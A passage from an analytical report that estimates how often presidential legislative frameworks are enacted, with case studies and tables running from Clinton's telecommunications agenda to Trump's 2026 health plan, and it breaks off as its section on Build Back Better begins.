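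This rate is a floor for White House requests, and probably a very low one. Members introduce many bills to make a point or please a constituency, and often introduce the same bill in both chambers. A bill also counts as a failure when Congress passes its contents as part of another bill. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 contained more than a dozen named acts but counts as one law. Most bills never get much attention, but Rudalevige writes that the president's initiatives almost always receive congressional attention and a place on the agenda, though this is little indication of whether they pass.

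The chance of becoming law is harder to estimate for a component that appears only in a framework. Such a component has the president's backing, which most bills lack, but until a member turns it into a bill, it is less far along than any bill already introduced in the House.

### Which rate to use for a framework

| Measure | Denominator | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proposals, Villalobos and colleagues | 496 sampled from presidential messages | 1949–2010 | 23% substantially in full, 44% at least in part |
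| State of the Union requests, Hoffman and Howard | 1,871 requests | 1965–2024 | 24% in full, 37% at least in part |
| Same, Trump and Biden only | 206 requests | 2017–2024, without 2022 | 14% in full, 21% at least in part |
| *Congressional Quarterly* request counts | Requests on the magazine's yearly lists | 1961–1965 | 27% to 69% approved |
| Support scores in Stathis | Roll calls on which the president took a clear position | Selected first years, 1953–1993 | 63% to 93% |
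| All bills | More than 15,000 bills | 2023–2025 | Under 2% |

The sample by Villalobos and colleagues fits a framework best. Each entry is one proposal within a presidential message, which is close to one component of a framework. The sample covers requests presidents made outside the annual speech, and its scale separates components that Congress enacted nearly whole from those of which it enacted only a fragment. The State of the Union count is a good check on this sample, but it includes one-line requests and requests for inaction, and its one-year window is short for a framework.

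The sample's one serious weakness is that it ends in 2010, and the State of the Union figures suggest that the success rate has fallen a lot since then. The rate fell even under unified government, with Trump in 2017 and 2018 and Biden in 2021 getting only 23 percent of their requests at least in part. For one component of a new framework, a reasonable starting range is 14 to 23 percent for full enactment and 21 to 44 percent for at least partial enactment. The lower end of each range deserves more weight because it is based on the Congresses of the last decade.

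These rates are for single components. For a framework with six components, assuming for now that each passes or fails independently, the chance that Congress enacts at least part of at least one is 97 percent at the older rates and 76 percent at the recent rates. The chance that it enacts all six substantially in full is about 1 in 6,400 even at the older rates.

The components of a president's request often share a bill, a sponsor and opponents, so they tend to pass or fail together. Clinton's 1993 health message contained nearly thirty broad proposals, and the plan failed as a whole. Eisenhower's January 1954 message on Social Security asked for wider coverage and made five further proposals, and he signed most of them into law that September. The chance that every component passes and the chance that none does are therefore both higher than if the components were independent. A forecaster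 who gives each of six components a 20 percent chance should not treat them as independent, especially if they all depend on the same bill.

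## Technology proposals from the White House, 1993 to 2025

In eight well-known technology proposals between 1993 and 2025, the White House made 35 requests that Congress could have enacted. Congress has enacted 12 of them in full and 5 in part. Only 7 of those 17 passed during the Congress that first received them.

I chose these eight proposals because people remember them, without a full search of the archives, so the success rate is probably too high. Three fit the inclusion rule loosely, because they were written mostly for agencies or because the formal document came late. Outcomes run to the end of the presidency that made the request, or to December 5, 2026 for the current one. "Fully" and "partly" have the same meanings as for the American Jobs Plan.

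### Clinton's telephone and internet agenda

The Clinton administration published *The National Information Infrastructure: Agenda for Action* on September 15, 1993. Most of it concerned grants and agency work, but it also promised to work with Congress on a communications reform law by the end of 1994. Vice President Al Gore's speeches that winter and a white paper in January 1994 filled in the details. The administration wanted four things that only Congress could provide:

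- competition in local telephone and cable service, which were mostly monopolies
- open access, meaning a duty on network owners to let rivals connect
- universal service, meaning affordable service for everyone
- a more flexible set of rules for companies building broadband networks

The House passed two telecommunications bills on June 28, 1994, with only a handful of votes against either. The Senate's version never reached a floor vote, and its sponsor, Ernest Hollings, gave up on it in September. Republicans won both chambers that November and started again with their own text. Clinton threatened to veto the House version in 1995, partly because it loosened limits on media ownership. Congress passed a compromise on February 1, 1996, by 414 to 16 in the House and 91 to 5 in the Senate, and Clinton signed it as the Telecommunications Act a week later.

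The Act opened local telephone markets, required the established companies to connect their rivals, and wrote universal service into law. Those three requests count as fully enacted. The fourth counts as partly enacted, because Congress let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) waive rules that competition had made unnecessary but dropped the white paper's proposal for a separate broadband regime. The process took 29 months and spanned two Congresses, with a change of party control between them.

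Clinton's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* came out on July 1, 1997. It is a harder document to code, since it was mainly a statement of principles for agencies and foreign governments. Four of its positions needed or invited federal legislation:

- **Internet taxes.** The White House opposed new taxes on internet commerce. Congress responded with the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Clinton signed on October 21, 1998, as part of a large year-end spending law. It barred states from taxing internet access or singling out online sales for three years, but states that already taxed access could continue. Because of the time limit and the exception, this counts as partly enacted. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.
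- **Copyright.** The White House wanted the United States to join two new international copyright treaties and change its law to match. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act did this. Clinton signed it on October 28, 1998, and it counts as fully enacted.
- **Electronic contracts and signatures.** The White House wanted uniform rules to make them valid. The Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act passed the House 426 to 4 and the Senate 87 to 0, and Clinton signed it on June 30, 2000. It also counts as fully enacted, though the 1997 document had looked mostly to uniform state laws.
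- **Encryption.** The administration wanted legislation to support "key recovery", a system for giving police access to encrypted data when they had legal authority. Congress never passed it.

### Obama's wireless and privacy plans

Barack Obama announced a wireless plan on February 10, 2011. The largest request was for incentive auctions, in which television stations volunteer to give up airwaves and receive a share of what mobile companies pay for them. The White House expected auctions to raise nearly $28 billion and proposed to spend $10.7 billion of it on a national network for police, firefighters and other emergency services, $5 billion on fast mobile service in rural areas, and $3 billion on a research fund.

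Congress passed the auctions and the emergency network on February 17, 2012, by 293 to 132 in the House and 60 to 36 in the Senate, and Obama signed the law five days later. Its main purpose was to extend an expiring payroll tax cut, and the expected auction money helped pay for it. The law gave the emergency network $7 billion and a band of airwaves that the FCC had been due to auction, which together come close to the original request. It cut the research fund to at most $300 million for public-safety research, so that proposal counts as partly enacted. It left out the $5 billion for rural service.

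This was the fastest success of the three Democratic presidencies, but it would count as a failure under a strict one-year window because it came 12 days too late.

The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights fared much worse. The White House published it on February 23, 2012, as a list of seven rights, such as control over one's personal data and limits on how much companies collect. The White House asked Congress to do five things: put the rights into law, let the Federal Trade Commission enforce them, give legal protection to companies that followed approved codes of conduct, override conflicting state privacy laws, and set one national rule for notifying customers of data breaches.

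The administration published its own draft bill only on February 27, 2015, three years later, when Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress. Privacy advocates thought the draft too weak, and technology companies thought it too burdensome. None of the five requests had become law when Obama left office.

### Cybersecurity, 2011 to 2015

Obama's cybersecurity proposal is the most useful case for a forecaster because it twice appeared to have failed. Members of Congress had introduced about 50 cybersecurity bills in the previous session, and the Senate majority leader, Harry Reid, and six committee chairs wrote to Obama asking for the administration's views. The White House released the proposal in response on May 12, 2011.

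The proposal contained nine numbered requests, in three groups: protecting the public, protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks, and protecting the government's own networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Laws Relating to Cybersecurity* (2014) describes the proposal as having seven parts.

The White House's most contested request would have had the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) identify the most important private operators of critical infrastructure. Those operators would have had to write security plans and submit them to outside auditors. A companion request would have let companies report cyber threats to DHS without fear of being sued.

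#### Two failed votes in 2012

Joseph Lieberman, an independent senator who chaired the homeland security committee, introduced a broad bill in February 2012. Like the White House proposal, it would have let DHS set security requirements for critical infrastructure. His revised bill of July 19, S. 3414, replaced the mandatory rules with voluntary practices and incentives to adopt them.

The concession did not win enough votes. According to the vote history in ProPublica's *S.3414*, the Senate voted 84 to 11 to begin debate on the bill, but the vote to end debate failed on August 2, by 52 to 46. The roll call in the Congressional Record's *Cloture Motion* (2012) shows that five Republicans voted yes and six Democrats voted no. One of the six was Reid, who supported the bill but had to vote with the winning side to be able to call for another vote. Counting him, 53 senators supported ending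 debate, seven fewer than needed.

Republican opponents and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, argued that the voluntary standards would turn into regulation. The Senate voted again on November 14, after Obama's re-election, and the bill failed with 51 votes in favor and 47 against, despite appeals from Defense Secretary Leon Panetta. The Hill's *Senate votes down Lieberman, Collins Cybersecurity Act a second time* called it a "bitter end" for the bill.

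The House had meanwhile passed four narrower bills in one week of April 2012, none of which the Senate considered. Obama opposed one of the four, an information-sharing bill called the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, according to Inside Privacy's *Analysis of President Obama's Information Sharing Legislation*. The article also gives privacy concerns as one reason that Obama's own version had failed. The 112th Congress ended in January 2013 without enacting any of the nine requests.

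#### Small laws first

In February 2013, Obama signed an executive order telling the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to work with industry on voluntary security standards for critical infrastructure. The order could not create the audits or the legal immunity, but it meant Congress no longer had to settle the most divisive subject, the standards. The Congressional Research Service notes that the next Congress's bills were narrower.

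Several of them passed in December 2014, in the last weeks of that Congress. One updated the law on the security of federal agencies' computers and confirmed DHS's role in overseeing it. Another gave a legal basis to the department's cybersecurity center, which shares information and helps companies and states on request. A bill on Border Patrol agents' pay also gave DHS new hiring powers. On December 12, the Congressional Research Service counted four such laws. Two months later, its specialist Fischer (2015) listed a fifth, on research and education, in his testimony to a House committee, *Statement of Eric A. Fischer*.

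None of these laws settled whether companies that shared threat information could be sued. For that the White House tried again.

#### The second proposal

Hackers broke into Sony Pictures in November 2014, and the administration blamed North Korea. According to PBS, the White House hoped that this and other attacks would push lawmakers to act. On January 13, 2015, it sent Congress new draft bills. The White House's *Securing Cyberspace* says they covered information sharing, cybercrime and data breach notices, and included revisions to parts of the 2011 proposal that Congress had not acted on. The bills no longer included the critical infrastructure plans.

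Fischer compared the new information-sharing draft with the bills then in Congress. The White House draft was arguably the narrowest, along with S. 456, a Senate bill largely modeled on the same approach. Both would have made the DHS center the federal hub for threat reports, and the White House draft would have protected companies only when they reported to that center or to certified private organizations. Competing bills also covered defensive countermeasures and gave intelligence agencies a larger role.

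Congress based the Cybersecurity Act of 2015 on bills that competed with S. 456. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Finally Passes the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2015) lists three source bills, one from the Senate intelligence committee and two from House committees. The House passed its two in April 2015, and the Senate passed its bill, which the final act closely resembles, on October 27.

The committees then had to merge the three versions, and both chambers had to pass the result before the year ended. Cooley's *Passage of Landmark Cyber Legislation Likely* (2015) explains that negotiators put it into the annual spending bill, where it became Division N of a $1.15 trillion package. On December 18, 2015, the House approved the spending bill by 316 to 113 and the Senate by 65 to 33, according to McCrimmon's *Massive Omnibus Bill Cleared by Senate, Heads to Obama* (2015). Obama signed it that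 day. Members who disliked the cybersecurity text could not vote against it without also voting against funding the government.

The law protected companies that share threat information, as Obama had asked in 2011 and again in 2015. It went further than his proposals by also authorizing companies to monitor their networks and use defensive measures, according to WilmerHale's *Congress Enacts Major Cybersecurity Legislation*. But it was weaker in that most of its information-sharing provisions expired after ten years, according to Akin Gump's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Legislation Passes in Omnibus*.

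#### Nine requests, four and a half years later

| Request of May 2011 | What Congress enacted | Score | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national rule for data breach notices | Nothing | No | |
| Tougher penalties for computer crime | Nothing matching | No | |
| DHS help for companies and states that ask | Legal basis for the DHS center, 2014 | Fully | 43 |
| Legal protection for sharing threat information | Cybersecurity Act of 2015 | Fully | 55 |
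| Security plans and audits for critical infrastructure | Voluntary standards only | No | |
| Updated law on federal computer security | Federal Information Security Modernization Act, 2014 | Fully | 43 |
| Flexible hiring at DHS and staff exchanges with industry | Hiring powers, 2014 | Partly | 43 |
| Permanent DHS authority to block attacks on federal networks | Authority for seven years, 2015 | Partly | 55 |
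| Ban on state laws requiring local data centers | Nothing | No | |

Three years after the Senate vote in November 2012, Congress had enacted five of the nine requests at least in part, although a forecaster at the time of the vote would reasonably have put the whole proposal's chances close to zero. Those five either concerned the government's own computers or offered private companies help and legal protection. Requests that would have put new duties on companies failed, as did both requests to override state laws.

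The case also shows how repeated proposals can distort a count. The January 2015 package would score one full success, one partial success and one failure. The partial success is on cybercrime, where the 2015 law met one of several requests by extending a ban on trading stolen American financial data overseas. But treating the package as a separate proposal would count the information-sharing law twice, so the totals below include only the 2011 version.

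### Biden's chip subsidies and platform rules

Most of the American Jobs Plan is classified as infrastructure. The technology count includes only its semiconductor request, which Congress met in full through the CHIPS and Science Act.

Congress had already created the chip subsidy programs in the defense act for fiscal year 2021, which became law over Donald Trump's veto on January 1, 2021, but had not funded them. The Senate passed a broad technology bill that included the funding in June 2021, by 68 to 32. The House passed a different bill in February 2022, and negotiations over the two stalled on trade and other subjects. Congressional leaders then cut the package down to the chip funding, a tax credit and research programs, and put it into an unrelated House spending bill. The CHIPS and Science Act passed the Senate by 64 to 33 on July 27, 2022, and the House by 243 to 187 the next day.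 Joe Biden signed it on August 9, 16 months after the plan came out.

Biden's requests on online platforms went nowhere. On September 8, 2022, the White House published six principles for reform:

- more competition in the technology industry
- federal privacy protections
- stronger protections for children online
- an end to special legal protections for large platforms
- more transparency about algorithms and content moderation
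- a stop to discriminatory automated decisions

The fourth concerned Section 230, the provision that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress had passed it as part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

Two of these ideas had strong support in Congress. A House committee had approved a general privacy bill by 53 to 2 that July, but House leaders never brought it to the floor. The Senate passed a bill on children's safety and privacy by 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before the Congress ended. A forecaster relying only on these votes would have expected at least one of the bills to become law.

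Under the strictest reading, all six count as failures. A generous coder could cite two laws. A December 2022 spending law raised fees on the largest mergers and helped state attorneys general keep antitrust cases in the courts they had chosen. An April 2024 law barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries. Neither law sets general rules for platforms or privacy, so both requests count here as not enacted.

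### Trump's crypto requests

The second Trump administration made two main requests about cryptocurrency, and they have had opposite results so far.

The first was for a law on stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. On January 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order supporting them and setting up a working group to propose legislation. On March 7, at a White House meeting with the industry, he asked for a stablecoin bill before Congress's August recess. Senators had already introduced one, the GENIUS Act, which failed its first procedural vote on May 8 by 48 to 49. After changes to the text, it passed the Senate by 68 to 30 on June 17 and the House by 308 to 122 on July 17. Trump signed it the next day, a little over four months after his March request.

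The working group published its report on July 30, 12 days after the signing. A coder who counts only laws passed after a framework is published would have to leave out the stablecoin law.

The second request was for a market structure law, which would settle which federal regulator oversees each kind of crypto trading. The House passed its version, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, on July 17, 2025, by 294 to 134. The Senate Banking Committee approved a version by 15 to 9 after nearly a year of negotiation between the parties.

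On August 8, 2026, the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, filed for a vote on whether to take up the bill, with a dispute over rewards for people who hold stablecoins still unresolved (Stablecoin Insider, *Thune Files Cloture on CLARITY Act, Setting Up September 15 Vote*, 2026). The motion failed 49 to 50 on September 15, 11 votes short of the 60 it needed. Nam (2026), in *This bill could reshape crypto in America*, called it a "stinging defeat". The cybersecurity bill of 2012 had easily cleared this first step. Senators did not vote on the crypto bill's contents because the Senate never took it up (EconoTimes, *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback*, 2026).

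The bill can still pass until January 3, 2027, but its chances are slim. *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process* (Bulusu, 2026) cites an industry study that found passage in the lame-duck session "possible but unlikely". Bybit, a crypto exchange with reason to be hopeful, co-wrote the study, so the real odds are probably no better. *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by December 1, two House Democrats, Steven Horsford and Josh Gottheimer, were talking about a new version in 2027. For now the request counts as not enacted, though Trump's term has two years left.

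### The counts

| Proposal | Requests | Fully | Partly | Not enacted | Enacted at least in part in the same Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information infrastructure, 1993 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Electronic commerce, 1997 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wireless, February 2011 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cybersecurity, May 2011 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Consumer privacy, 2012 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Chip subsidies, 2021 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
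| Online platforms, 2022 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Crypto, 2025 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **35** | **12 (34%)** | **5 (14%)** | **18 (51%)** | **7 (20%)** |

Of the eight frameworks, Congress enacted none in full, six in part and two not at all. This count includes the American Jobs Plan as a whole rather than only its chip request.

The 17 successes took very different routes and lengths of time.

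| Enacted requests | Law signed | Vehicle | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four on telecommunications | February 1996 | Its own bill | 29 |
| Internet taxes | October 1998 | Year-end spending law | 16 |
| Copyright | October 1998 | Its own bill | 16 |
| Electronic signatures | June 2000 | Its own bill | 36 |
| Three on wireless | February 2012 | Payroll tax law | 12 |
| Two on federal cybersecurity | December 2014 | Their own bills | 43 |
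| DHS hiring | December 2014 | Border Patrol pay bill | 43 |
| Information sharing and network protection | December 2015 | Year-end spending law | 55 |
| Chip subsidies | August 2022 | Unrelated House bill, rewritten | 16 |
| Stablecoins | July 2025 | Its own bill | 4 |

The median successful proposal took 29 months to become law, longer than the two years a Congress lasts. A forecast should therefore start much lower for a question that closes at the end of the current Congress than for one that closes at the end of the presidency. The rates in this list are 20 percent and 49 percent, respectively.

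### Which codings are disputable

Three doubtful cases raise the enactment rate. The 1993 and 1997 documents were mostly plans for agencies, and the stablecoin law came before the formal crypto report. Congress enacted, at least in part, 8 of the 10 requests in these proposals.

| Coding | Fully enacted | Enacted at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| As in the main table | 12 of 35 (34%) | 17 of 35 (49%) |
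| With credit for the two narrow laws under Biden | 12 of 35 (34%) | 19 of 35 (54%) |
| Without the three loosely fitting proposals | 6 of 25 (24%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Without them, and within the same Congress only | 3 of 25 (12%) | 4 of 25 (16%) |

The third row is close to the general record of presidential requests, of which 23 to 24 percent became law in full and 37 to 44 percent at least in part. Technology proposals do not seem to have much better or worse odds than other requests. The comparison is rough, though, because requests in the same document tend to pass or fail together, so the 35 requests carry about as much information as eight or ten independent ones.

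The choice of cases matters more than any single judgment. Electronic signatures could drop to "partly" because the White House had looked to the states. DHS help for companies could also drop because the department was already providing some. Neither change would affect the share enacted at least in part.

### What the successes had in common

Most of the proposals that became law had the support of an organized industry. Mobile companies wanted airwaves, chipmakers subsidies, film studios and record companies copyright protection, and banks and power companies immunity for sharing threat data. The Telecommunications Act put heavy duties on local telephone companies, but it also let them into long-distance and cable service. The privacy and platform proposals had no comparable industry behind them and offered large companies mostly new obligations. Industry support does not guarantee passage,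 as crypto companies found in September 2026.

Members of Congress had usually begun work on the subject before the White House made its proposal. They had drafted bills on stablecoins and internet taxes, and had authorized the chip programs but not yet funded them. This helps forecasters, who can check for a serious bill on the day a framework comes out.

Seven of the 17 requests became law as part of a bill on another subject. In 1998, 2012 and 2015, that bill was a spending or tax bill with a deadline. The seven don't include the chip funding, which Congress passed using the number of an unrelated bill.

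These patterns come from looking back at known outcomes, and with so few cases some may be luck. Requests to override state laws, for example, have had mixed results. Congress overrode state law in the Telecommunications Act, the internet tax ban and the electronic signatures law. It refused to for data breaches, which Obama raised in 2011, 2012 and 2015, for the location of data centers, and for consumer privacy in general.

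One possible reason is that the Clinton-era laws mainly stopped states from blocking or taxing a new kind of business, with some concessions. States that already taxed internet access could keep doing so, and states could replace the federal signature rules with a uniform law of their own. A national privacy or breach law has to replace state protections with federal ones, so members of Congress must first agree on how strict the federal ones should be. The data center request does not fit this explanation, because Congress did not pass it either, even though it was a plain ban on one kind of state law and left no strictness to negotiate.

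## Proposals on health, schools, immigration and infrastructure

In seven well-known proposals outside technology, the White House made 42 requests to Congress. Congress has enacted 5 of them in full and 9 in part. That is 33 percent enacted at least in part, compared with 49 percent for the technology list.

All seven proposals came out while the president's party held both chambers of Congress, so conditions for passing them were better than average. The cases are again famous, and outcomes are counted to the end of the presidency or to December 5, 2026. George W. Bush's Social Security proposal had only two main requests, one fewer than the inclusion rule requires, but it is included because it is so well known.

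### Clinton's Health Security plan, 1993

Bill Clinton presented his health care plan to Congress in September 1993, when Democrats held the Senate by 56 to 44 and the House by a wide margin. It would have guaranteed health insurance to everyone, mostly by making employers pay for part of their workers' coverage. People would have bought insurance through regional purchasing alliances, with a federal cap on how fast premiums could rise.

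The White House wrote a complete bill. House Majority Leader Richard Gephardt introduced it on November 20 with 103 cosponsors, all Democrats, according to ProPublica's *H.R.3600*. GovInfo's *S. 1757 (IS)* (1993) lists 29 cosponsors for the Senate version. James Jeffords of Vermont was the only Republican among them.

Ten House committees received the bill and seven reported a version of it. Ways and Means approved its version 20 to 18. Energy and Commerce, one of the three committees with the largest share of the bill, never reported a version. The House never held a floor vote, and the Senate majority leader, George Mitchell, declared reform dead about a year after Clinton's speech.

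People who worked on the Clinton health plan or studied it disagree about why it failed. Paul Starr, who helped write it in the White House, thinks the administration spent time designing a proposal when it should have been negotiating one (*What Happened to Health Care Reform?*, 1995). In 1993, 23 Republican senators had cosponsored a rival bill for universal coverage, and the main doctors' and insurers' associations had endorsed requiring employers to pay. By spring 1994 the Republicans expected to gain seats in November and had no reason to make a deal. Senator Robert Byrd had also refused to let the plan go through budget reconciliation, so it needed 60 votes in the Senate.

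*A Healthcare Reform Postmortem* (Hiebert-White, 1995) gives other explanations. Opponents spent an estimated $120 million to $300 million on lobbying, while the Democratic National Committee spent $12 million to $15 million supporting the plan. The political scientist Hugh Heclo thought the plan's scope made success unlikely from the start, since only one of six attempts at major health reform in the past century had greatly expanded coverage.

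Steinmo and Watts (1994), in *It's the Institutions, Stupid!*, made the strongest claim of this kind, arguing while the bill was still in committee that American political institutions would prevent comprehensive reform. Steinmo and Watts (1995) traces the same obstacle back to Franklin Roosevelt. They were right about 1994, but "always fails", in the 1995 title, was too strong. In 2010 Congress passed the Affordable Care Act, which extended coverage to millions of people, though Democrats had needed 60 Senate seats to get their main bill through that chamber.

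Managed Care's *How We Got It Anyway* names seven main elements of the Clinton plan. Leaving out public health spending, which is too vague to score, and combining the alliances with their federal overseer gives five requests:

- **Universal coverage.** Congress created the Children's Health Insurance Program in August 1997, 46 months after the speech. It covers only children in families with modest incomes, so this counts as partly enacted.
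- **Insurance that people keep when they change jobs.** A 1996 law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, limited insurers' power to exclude existing illnesses. It took 35 months and also counts as partly enacted.
- **Drug benefits for older people.** Congress added these to Medicare in 2003, almost three years after Clinton left office, so they count as not enacted.
- **Purchasing alliances.** Congress never created them.
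- **Patients' rights.** Both chambers passed bills in Clinton's second term but never agreed on a common text.

A Republican Congress passed both of the successful pieces, with large majorities from both parties.

### Trump's health care plan, 2026

Donald Trump took the opposite approach to drafting with the Great Healthcare Plan of January 15, 2026, a short outline without bill text. Republicans held both chambers, with 53 Senate seats. In a video message quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Offers Healthcare ‘Framework,’ Asks Congress to Act* (2026), Trump told Congress to pass "this framework into law without delay".

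The White House fact sheet contains nine requests:

1. Write into law the administration's "most-favored-nation" deals, which tie American drug prices to those in other rich countries.
2. Let people buy more medicines without a prescription.
3. Send insurance subsidies to individuals instead of insurers.
4. Fund a program that lowers patients' out-of-pocket costs.
5. End payments from pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs), which run drug coverage for insurers and employers, to insurance brokers.
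6. Make insurers compare their rates and coverage in plain English.
7. Make insurers publish how much of their revenue goes to claims.
8. Make insurers publish how often they reject claims and how long patients wait for care.
9. Make providers and insurers who take Medicare or Medicaid post their prices.

No enacted law appears to contain any of the nine. The closest candidate is the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026, which Trump signed on February 3, only 19 days after releasing the plan. The Senate passed it 71 to 29, according to AJMC's *New Legislation Aims to Address Transparency in PBMs* (2026). *Republicans Secure Key Health Care Wins Through Regular-Order Appropriations Process* (2026), from Senate Republican Leader John Thune's office, presents the law's PBM rules as a step toward the goals of Trump's plan.

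The claim is weak on both attribution and content. The rules drew on the PBM Reform Act of 2025 and other earlier proposals, according to Mintz's *Congress Passes Landmark PBM Reform in 2026 Spending Bill* (2026), and congressional leaders reached their deal on January 20, five days after Trump's announcement. The rules require PBMs to disclose what they are paid and pass all drug rebates on to health plans, according to *Yellow Alert* (2026) from CIAB, a trade group for insurance brokers. Trump had instead asked for an end to PBMs' payments to brokers. A generous coder could still call the request partly enacted.

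The drug price request made little progress, even though Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare and Medicaid, called it the main pillar of Trump's plan, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump outlines new ‘Great Healthcare Plan’ for Congress* (2026). KFF's *President Trump Proposes Codifying MFN Drug Pricing Deals* (2026) noted on the day the plan came out that key details were missing. A related House bill, introduced in March, had no cosponsors and had not moved past referral to committee, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 7837* (2026). The chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee praised the plan the day after its release, but praise is a much weaker commitment than a markup.

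LaPointe (2026), in *Republicans contend with lack of drug policy action, despite controlling Congress*, blames industry pushback and delays for the lack of progress on drug prices. The missing detail probably also mattered, since members had no common text to negotiate. Trump's plan has two years left, but Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Armour and Seitz (2026), in *Democrats’ Election Rout Is Poised To Dramatically Reorder Federal Health Policy*, report that Trump does not want to spend those years vetoing everything. In late November, committee leaders were already looking for ways to pay for a possible health package, according to National Journal's *Committee leaders seek new pay-fors for potential health care package* (2026). It could include some of the nine, most likely the ones on transparency.

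### Bush's education blueprint, 2001

George W. Bush released a blueprint called No Child Left Behind on January 23, 2001, three days after taking office. It described a law but did not include the legal text. Republicans had a narrow House majority and controlled the 50–50 Senate through the vice president's vote. They lost the Senate in June, when Senator Jeffords left the party.

The bill survived the change of control. Bush had met members of both parties in Texas before the inauguration, and the negotiators included two leading Democrats on education, Edward Kennedy in the Senate and George Miller in the House. The House passed its version 384 to 45 in May, and the Senate passed its own 91 to 8 in June. In December the House passed the final text 381 to 41 and the Senate passed it 87 to 10. Bush signed it on January 8, 2002, less than a year after the blueprint.

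| Request | What Congress enacted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly reading and math tests in grades 3 to 8 | The same | Fully |
| Consequences for schools that do not improve | A series of escalating steps | Fully |
| A program to improve early reading | Reading First | Fully |
| Flexible grants for teacher quality | The same | Fully |
| Federal money for pupils to leave failing schools, including for private schools | Transfers to other public schools, and tutoring | Partly |
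| Freedom from federal program rules for states that promise results | A trial for up to seven states | Partly |

Bush gave up private school vouchers early. The House removed them, and the Senate rejected a small trial by 58 to 41.

Bush's willingness to bargain is one explanation for the success. Another is that Congress had to renew the main federal school law because its authorization had run out. Laws Clinton signed in 1994 had also pushed states to set standards and test pupils, and centrist Democrats had a similar bill. Some accounts also credit the unity that followed the September 11 attacks, which may have helped the negotiators finish, but both chambers had passed their bills by huge margins months before the attacks.

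### Bush's Social Security proposal, 2005

In his State of the Union address on February 2, 2005, Bush asked Congress to let workers under 55 put part of their Social Security payroll taxes into personal investment accounts. In April he also asked that future benefits grow more slowly for better-off retirees. Republicans held 55 Senate seats and a solid House majority. The administration never sent Congress a bill. Several members wrote their own, but neither chamber voted on one. The effort ended eight or nine months after it began. Both requests count as not enacted.

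Democrats opposed the accounts almost unanimously, and Republicans could not agree on how to pay for them. Diverting workers' taxes into the accounts would have left too little money for current retirees, so the government would have had to borrow heavily. The White House also conceded that the accounts alone would not fix the program's finances.

Bush writes in his memoir that he should have put immigration before Social Security in his second term. The political scientist George Edwards argues in *Governing by Campaigning* that presidents can rarely change public opinion by campaigning for a policy. Bush toured the country for months to promote his Social Security proposal, and support for his handling of the issue fell. If Edwards is right, a different order would not have saved the proposal.

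### Trump's infrastructure plan, 2018

The White House published a legislative outline for infrastructure of about 50 pages on February 12, 2018. Republicans held both chambers of Congress, with 51 seats in the Senate. The outline proposed $200 billion in federal money over ten years, which the administration hoped would bring total investment to $1.5 trillion, mostly from states, cities and private investors. Its other main requests were wider use of federal loans and tax-exempt bonds, faster environmental permits, and changes to job training.

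Congress never turned the outline into a single bill. House Speaker Paul Ryan said within weeks that members would take up infrastructure in pieces. One piece, a law on career and technical education, passed that July, so job training counts as partly enacted after six months. The House had passed a version of that law in 2017, before the outline existed. A water law in October changed a federal loan program, but too little to count as enacting the request on loans and bonds.

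Democrats objected that the federal share was too small and that Trump's budget cut other infrastructure programs. The White House thought Democrats did not want to give Trump a victory before the midterm elections. Republicans also had reason to hesitate, because they had just passed a large tax cut and a spending deal. In 2019, with Democrats in control of the House, Trump and Democratic leaders agreed on a goal of $2 trillion for infrastructure. Three weeks later, Trump walked out of a meeting on how to pay for it, refusing to work with Democrats while they investigated his administration.

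### Trump's immigration framework, 2018

On January 25, 2018, the White House sent Congress a one-page framework with four requests:

- legal status and a path to citizenship for about 1.8 million people brought to the country as children
- a $25 billion fund for a border wall and other security
- an end to most family sponsorship beyond spouses and young children
- an end to the visa lottery for people from countries that send few immigrants

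Republicans again had 51 senators. Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, wrote the framework into an amendment in less than three weeks. On February 15 the Senate held four votes on immigration amendments, each of which needed 60 votes to advance.

| Amendment | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status, with no money for a wall | 52 | 47 |
| Penalties for cities that limit cooperation with immigration officers | 54 | 45 |
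| Bipartisan compromise, with legal status and $25 billion for the border | 54 | 45 |
| Grassley's version of Trump's framework | 39 | 60 |

The president's own version received the fewest votes, with 14 Republicans voting against it. In June the House rejected two Republican bills, the first by 231 to 193 and the second, which was close to the framework, by 301 to 121.

Congress put about $1.4 billion into border barriers in the March 2018 spending law, two months after the framework, and similar sums in each of the next three years. The total was roughly a fifth of the $25 billion requested, so the border request counts as partly enacted. Congress did not enact the other three requests.

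Supporters of the compromise blamed the White House, which had threatened a veto just before the vote. The administration blamed Democrats for refusing to cut legal immigration. The deadline had also become less pressing. Trump had ordered an end to the program protecting many of these immigrants from deportation, starting in March, but in January a federal judge kept it running.

### Biden's Build Back Better framework, 2021

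Joe Biden announced this $1.75 trillion framework on October 28, 2021. House committees had been drafting for months, and they released a full bill the same day. Democrats had a narrow House majority and a 50–50 Senate in which the vice president could break ties. They planned to use reconciliation, so in practice any Democratic senator could block the bill.

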